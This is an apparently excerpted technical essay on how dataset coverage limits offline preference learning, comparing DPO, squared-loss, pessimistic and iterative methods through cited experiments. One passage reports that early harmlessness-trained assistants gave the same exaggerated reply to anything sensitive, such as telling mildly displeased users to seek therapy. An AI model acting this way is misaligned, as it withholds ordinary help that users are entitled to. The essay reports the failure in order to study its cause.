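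In the four-response construction, the penalised game excludes $d$ because the reference policy never produces it. The remaining responses all tie, so the equilibrium is the reference policy, which the learner finds without any data. In both worlds, $d$ beats that policy 75% of the time.

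## What real comparison datasets provide

The theorems take a dataset's coverage as given, but a developer with a real dataset of long responses does not know its coverage. The figures researchers quote suggest it is hopelessly poor.

### A density ratio of 72 billion

Ye and colleagues write that during RLHF training the average density ratio between the trained policy and the policy it started from exceeds $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. On 15,000 prompts, they calculated an average KL divergence of 456 between two language models of the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, and $e^{456}$ has 199 digits. They conclude that coverage coefficients are probably extremely large in practice, and that a learner is unlikely to find the optimal policy from comparisons collected beforehand.

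The first figure, $e^{25}$, is credited to a plot in Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The plot shows the fitted reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting policy, not a density ratio. A square root equal to 5 means a divergence of 25, which is presumably where the exponent comes from. This works as a lower bound because, by Jensen's inequality, the average density ratio is at least the exponential of the KL divergence.

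The probability ratio between the trained policy and the starting policy is large mostly because responses are long. If a response has 200 tokens and the trained policy makes each one 13% more likely than the starting policy did, the ratio for the whole response is about $e^{25}$.

The figure still does not measure single-policy concentrability. Its denominator is the starting policy, but the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected came from several models, some of them already trained with RLHF. Its numerator is the policy that training happened to produce, which the KL penalty barely constrained. The weight on that penalty was 0.001, so a divergence of 25 carried a penalty of only 0.025 in reward. A reward difference of that size changes a preference probability from 50% to 50.6%.

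For a greedy learner, the coverage of that policy matters. A pessimistic learner's guarantee depends instead on coverage of the comparator, and some useful comparators are much closer to the data distribution. One example is the policy that draws 16 responses from the data distribution and returns the one with the highest true reward. A response's chance of being among the 16 draws is at most 16 times its probability under the data distribution, so this policy's density ratio never exceeds 16, however long the responses are. Running the policy requires knowing the true reward, but a guarantee of nearly matching it would be useful.

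Ye and colleagues also do not specify which model's responses the Gemma figure averages over. If the data come from the 7B model, only an average over the 2B model's responses would bound the 2B model's coefficient.

### Why the relevant coefficient may be far smaller

Suppose a response has 200 words, each either vivid or plain. The policy that generated the data picks a vivid word half the time, and the comparator does so three quarters of the time. The reward is an unknown constant times the number of vivid words.

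| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the comparator from the data | 26 |
| Average density ratio $C_1$ | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Bound on $C_r^2$ from the density ratio | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| $C_{\text{lin}}^2$ | 25 |

The comparator's responses contain 150 vivid words on average and the recorded responses 100, while two recorded responses typically differ by 10. So $C_{\text{lin}}$ is $50/10 = 5$. A divergence like the one in Bai and colleagues' plot is therefore compatible with a coefficient of 25. Ye and colleagues' theorem uses a coefficient relative to a class of preference functions. Density ratios give only an upper bound on this coefficient, so their KL figures do not show that it is large.

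Bai and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for the smaller number. Models with 52 billion parameters generated almost all of the comparison data, and responses from much smaller models tend to be unlike the data the reward models were fitted to. Yet policies more than fifty times smaller improved when trained against these reward models, although their training was less stable. The reward models must therefore have generalized to some extent to responses that were rare in the data.

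Nobody can look up the coefficient for a real dataset, because it depends on which reward functions the class contains, and no one can list those for a neural network. In the example, suppose the reward also depends on a phrase that occurs in 1 of 10,000 recorded responses and in half of the comparator's. If the phrase appears independently of the vivid words, $C_{\text{lin}}^2$ rises from 25 to about 1,275. If the phrase never occurs in the data, the coefficient is infinite. The recorded responses are practically the same in all of these cases, so the analyst would have to know beforehand that the phrase matters.

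Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that the worst case is as bad as the density ratio. They measure coverage by how much the features vary under the target policy and under the sampling policy. With one prompt and a separate parameter for every response, this coverage can grow as $e^R$, where $R$ limits the distance between the parameters of the two policies. Any learner that sees only $n$ pairs from the base policy then has a worst-case expected KL divergence from the target of at least the order of

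$$\min\left\{\frac{C}{n},\; \frac{1}{d^2}\right\},$$

where $C$ is the coverage coefficient and $d$ the number of responses. If a different language model wrote the responses, its coverage replaces that of the base policy. Real models lie somewhere between this case and the vivid words, and no experiment described below locates them.

### One dataset, four training objectives

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, put a coefficient of this kind into a bound for a whole family of methods like DPO. Their $C$ is the largest ratio between a candidate reward's squared error under the target policy and its squared error under the data, after subtracting the average error for each prompt. If the candidate's training loss exceeds the best possible by $\varepsilon$, then

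$$\text{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

Here $c$ is the curvature of the loss, and $R$ bounds the difference in log-ratio between two responses to a prompt. The target $\pi^\star$ is the policy that minimises the loss on every pair, so it depends on the method.

The bound favours the squared loss, whose curvature is constant, over the logistic loss of DPO, which flattens as the gap between two responses grows. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR, a standard summarisation benchmark. They trained with each loss twice, once measuring probabilities relative to the reference policy, as DPO does, and once without this normalisation. A Gemini model then judged the summaries against those of the initial policy.

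The logistic and squared losses improved the model at a similar rate for about 2,000 steps. After that, the two logistic variants collapsed, while the squared-loss variants stayed stable.

| Loss | Normalised by the reference policy | Measured $R$ | Measured curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | no | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | no | 4.9 | 2.0 |

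Dropping the normalisation made the summaries slightly but consistently worse with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the unnormalised version was slightly ahead early on and fell behind after about 5,000 steps, but both versions had already collapsed by then, so that comparison means little.

Of the quantities measured in these experiments, $R$ is the closest to an observed density ratio. In the DPO run, training multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about $e^{73}$, or $6 \times 10^{31}$, compared with the initial model. With the squared loss, the factor was about 108. But these ratios are for the recorded responses, while a concentrability coefficient averages over the responses that the policy produces. In the logistic runs, the probabilities of both recorded responses fell sharply, with the rejected response's falling faster. The policy had shifted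 probability to other responses, whose ratios were not reported.

All four runs used the same comparisons, so the collapse cannot come from a difference in the data. The choice of loss therefore determines how far a policy moves from a given dataset. The collapse does not show how large $C$ was, and the bound does not explain the collapse quantitatively, because the factor $e^R/2$ is about $3 \times 10^{31}$ for DPO, which makes the bound vacuous.

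### Pessimistic methods on other models' responses

Splitting a comparison dataset can also reveal overoptimization. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, fitted a reward model to each, trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but the second model's scores later fell below the first's. This check detects errors caused by which comparisons happened to fall in one half, but misses errors that both models share because neither half contains the relevant responses. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models' failures may be correlated.

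PEPO, which combines policies trained on separate parts of the data, relies on the same kind of disagreement. Barla and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a pool of language models, including GPT-4, wrote four responses to each prompt and GPT-4 scored them. The version they used pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three. Developers who train a 7B model on this dataset cannot compute the probabilities that the pool's proprietary models gave to those responses, so χPO's assumption that the reference policy generated the data does not hold.

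| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The percentages are win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of test instructions, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled out once the ensemble had two or three members.

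The result is consistent with the coverage explanation but doesn't confirm it. The ensemble differs from χPO in more than its treatment of the unknown data distribution, and the version that produced these numbers takes the minimum token by token, which the theorem does not cover. The comparison also uses each method's best epoch, which an offline learner has no reliable way to find. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss picked a worse model.

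Barla and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they set the coverage themselves. It has three actions, which make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the second is the best. The density ratio for always taking the best action is 1.08, and the largest for any policy is 33. When the reference policy was the data distribution, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. Barla and colleagues then kept the data but switched to a reference policy that takes the third action 99.95% of the time. Relative to this reference, always taking the best action has a ratio of 4,000. χPO now treated the best action as uncertain and avoided it, and DPO still failed, while PEPO found the best action given enough data. The methods behaved as the theory predicts in this experiment, where the coefficients are known, but that is little evidence about which regime UltraFeedback is in.

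*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (Xu et al., 2025) proposes PRC, which first fits a reward and then optimises only over policies whose actions the data support. Shrinking the policy class in this way makes the all-policy condition easier to meet, but it rules out every action outside the data. The paper reports high learning efficiency on several robotic control datasets. Good performance there shows that the supported actions were enough for the task, but not how well the data covered the best policy.

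### How much a fixed dataset already gives

Ye and colleagues' experiments are more favourable to offline learning than their argument about density ratios is. They sampled two responses to each of 60,000 prompts from a 7B model and labelled the pairs with a fitted preference model. They then trained offline with IPO, which uses the squared loss. According to the same preference model, the trained policy beat the initial model 71%, 80% and 88% of the time as the penalty for moving away from the initial model fell from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.1. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge and opponent, offline training raised the win rate from 4.6% to 9.4%. Their online method, which sampled new responses in three rounds, reached 17.7%, but it also had the preference model rank four responses per prompt, so it received more feedback as well as better-placed feedback.

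Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison for DPO with an 8B Llama model, using a fixed reward model to produce the labels. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| One round on the initial model's responses | 39.8% |
| Three passes over a fixed dataset | 41.3% |
| Three rounds, each with responses from the current policy | 45.4% |

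The fixed dataset accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. On TL;DR, DPO on the first round's data stopped improving early and got worse after the first epoch, while DPO with fresh responses kept improving over five rounds. The TL;DR experiment used a smaller model and five runs per method.

Kim and colleagues attribute the iterative method's advantage to coverage. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch of responses covers the target better. By their theorem, the saving is large. Offline learning needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while the iterative method needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C$, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. However, the experiments cannot rule out that the iterative method did better simply because it had more labels. It used five rounds of fresh responses,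 which gave it five times as many labels as the offline run, which used only the first batch.

### What a collector can choose

Bai and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, holding the number of labels fixed. They trained one 52B policy on about 44,000 comparisons from their base dataset, mostly between responses of early models. They trained a second policy, with the same settings, on a mixture of the same size, drawn in equal parts from the base dataset, from responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is one pair of runs, and producing the mixture required more than its 44,000 labels, because the later models had been trained on earlier comparisons.

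A bound on density ratios suggests why it helped. If a policy supplies a share $w$ of the responses, its density ratio against the data is at most $1/w$. The RLHF-trained models, taken together, therefore had a ratio of at most about 3 against the mixture, however far they had moved from the starting policy. Giving 10% of a dataset to a promising policy caps that policy's ratio at 10 and raises every other policy's ratio by at most about 11%. The comparisons must also link the sources, or we can't tell from the data which source is better.

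Comparisons between responses of similar quality are harder to predict. A reward model fitted to all of the data predicted 74% of the held-out labels for the base responses, 70% for the selected ones and 67% for those from the RLHF-trained models. A learner also needs these closer comparisons to tell good responses from slightly better ones.

Some datasets contain no good responses. To make their assistant harmless, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke it and pick the more harmful of two replies. Marking the worse reply instead of the better one makes no difference for a single pair, but it did beyond the first turn of a conversation, and the data contained no examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as telling users who expressed mild displeasure to seek therapy. These policies scored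 in the upper tail of the harmlessness data, where there were few comparisons. No penalty can recover the missing answers. As a partial remedy, Bai and colleagues trained on a larger share of ordinary requests, and they planned to collect new data in which people choose the best reply.

Collectors can also choose responses for what the comparison will reveal. Kim and colleagues construct such a design from the features alone, before anyone has labelled a pair. For each prompt it picks the mix of responses whose features spread out enough that no response lies far outside them, and then it weights the prompts in the same way. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from this design, and the design is also the baseline, their result implies that

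$$C_{\text{lin}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{d^2}{2}$$

for every policy, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features the coefficient is at most 200, so even a greedy learner has coverage of anything it might output.

In the example with vivid words, the design would consist of responses with only vivid words and responses with none, which lowers the comparator's $C_{\text{lin}}^2$ from 25 to 0.125. But if each vivid word adds 0.05 to the reward, the two extremes differ by 10, compared with 0.5 for a typical pair in the original data, and such lopsided comparisons carry little information. Kim and colleagues avoid this loss of information by assuming that rewards stay bounded as the problem grows. The design also requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments test fresh sampling instead of this design.

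Their full method collects data in two rounds, taking half of each round's data from the design and half from the current policy. Only the first round is possible with a single fixed dataset.

When a dataset contains trajectories but no preference labels, researchers can still choose which pairs to have labelled. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, a method that fits a model of the environment to the stored trajectories, simulates new ones and asks people to compare those. It is pessimistic about situations outside the data but optimistic when selecting comparisons, so that people compare behaviour that might be the best. The number of samples it needs still depends on how well the stored trajectories cover the optimal policy.
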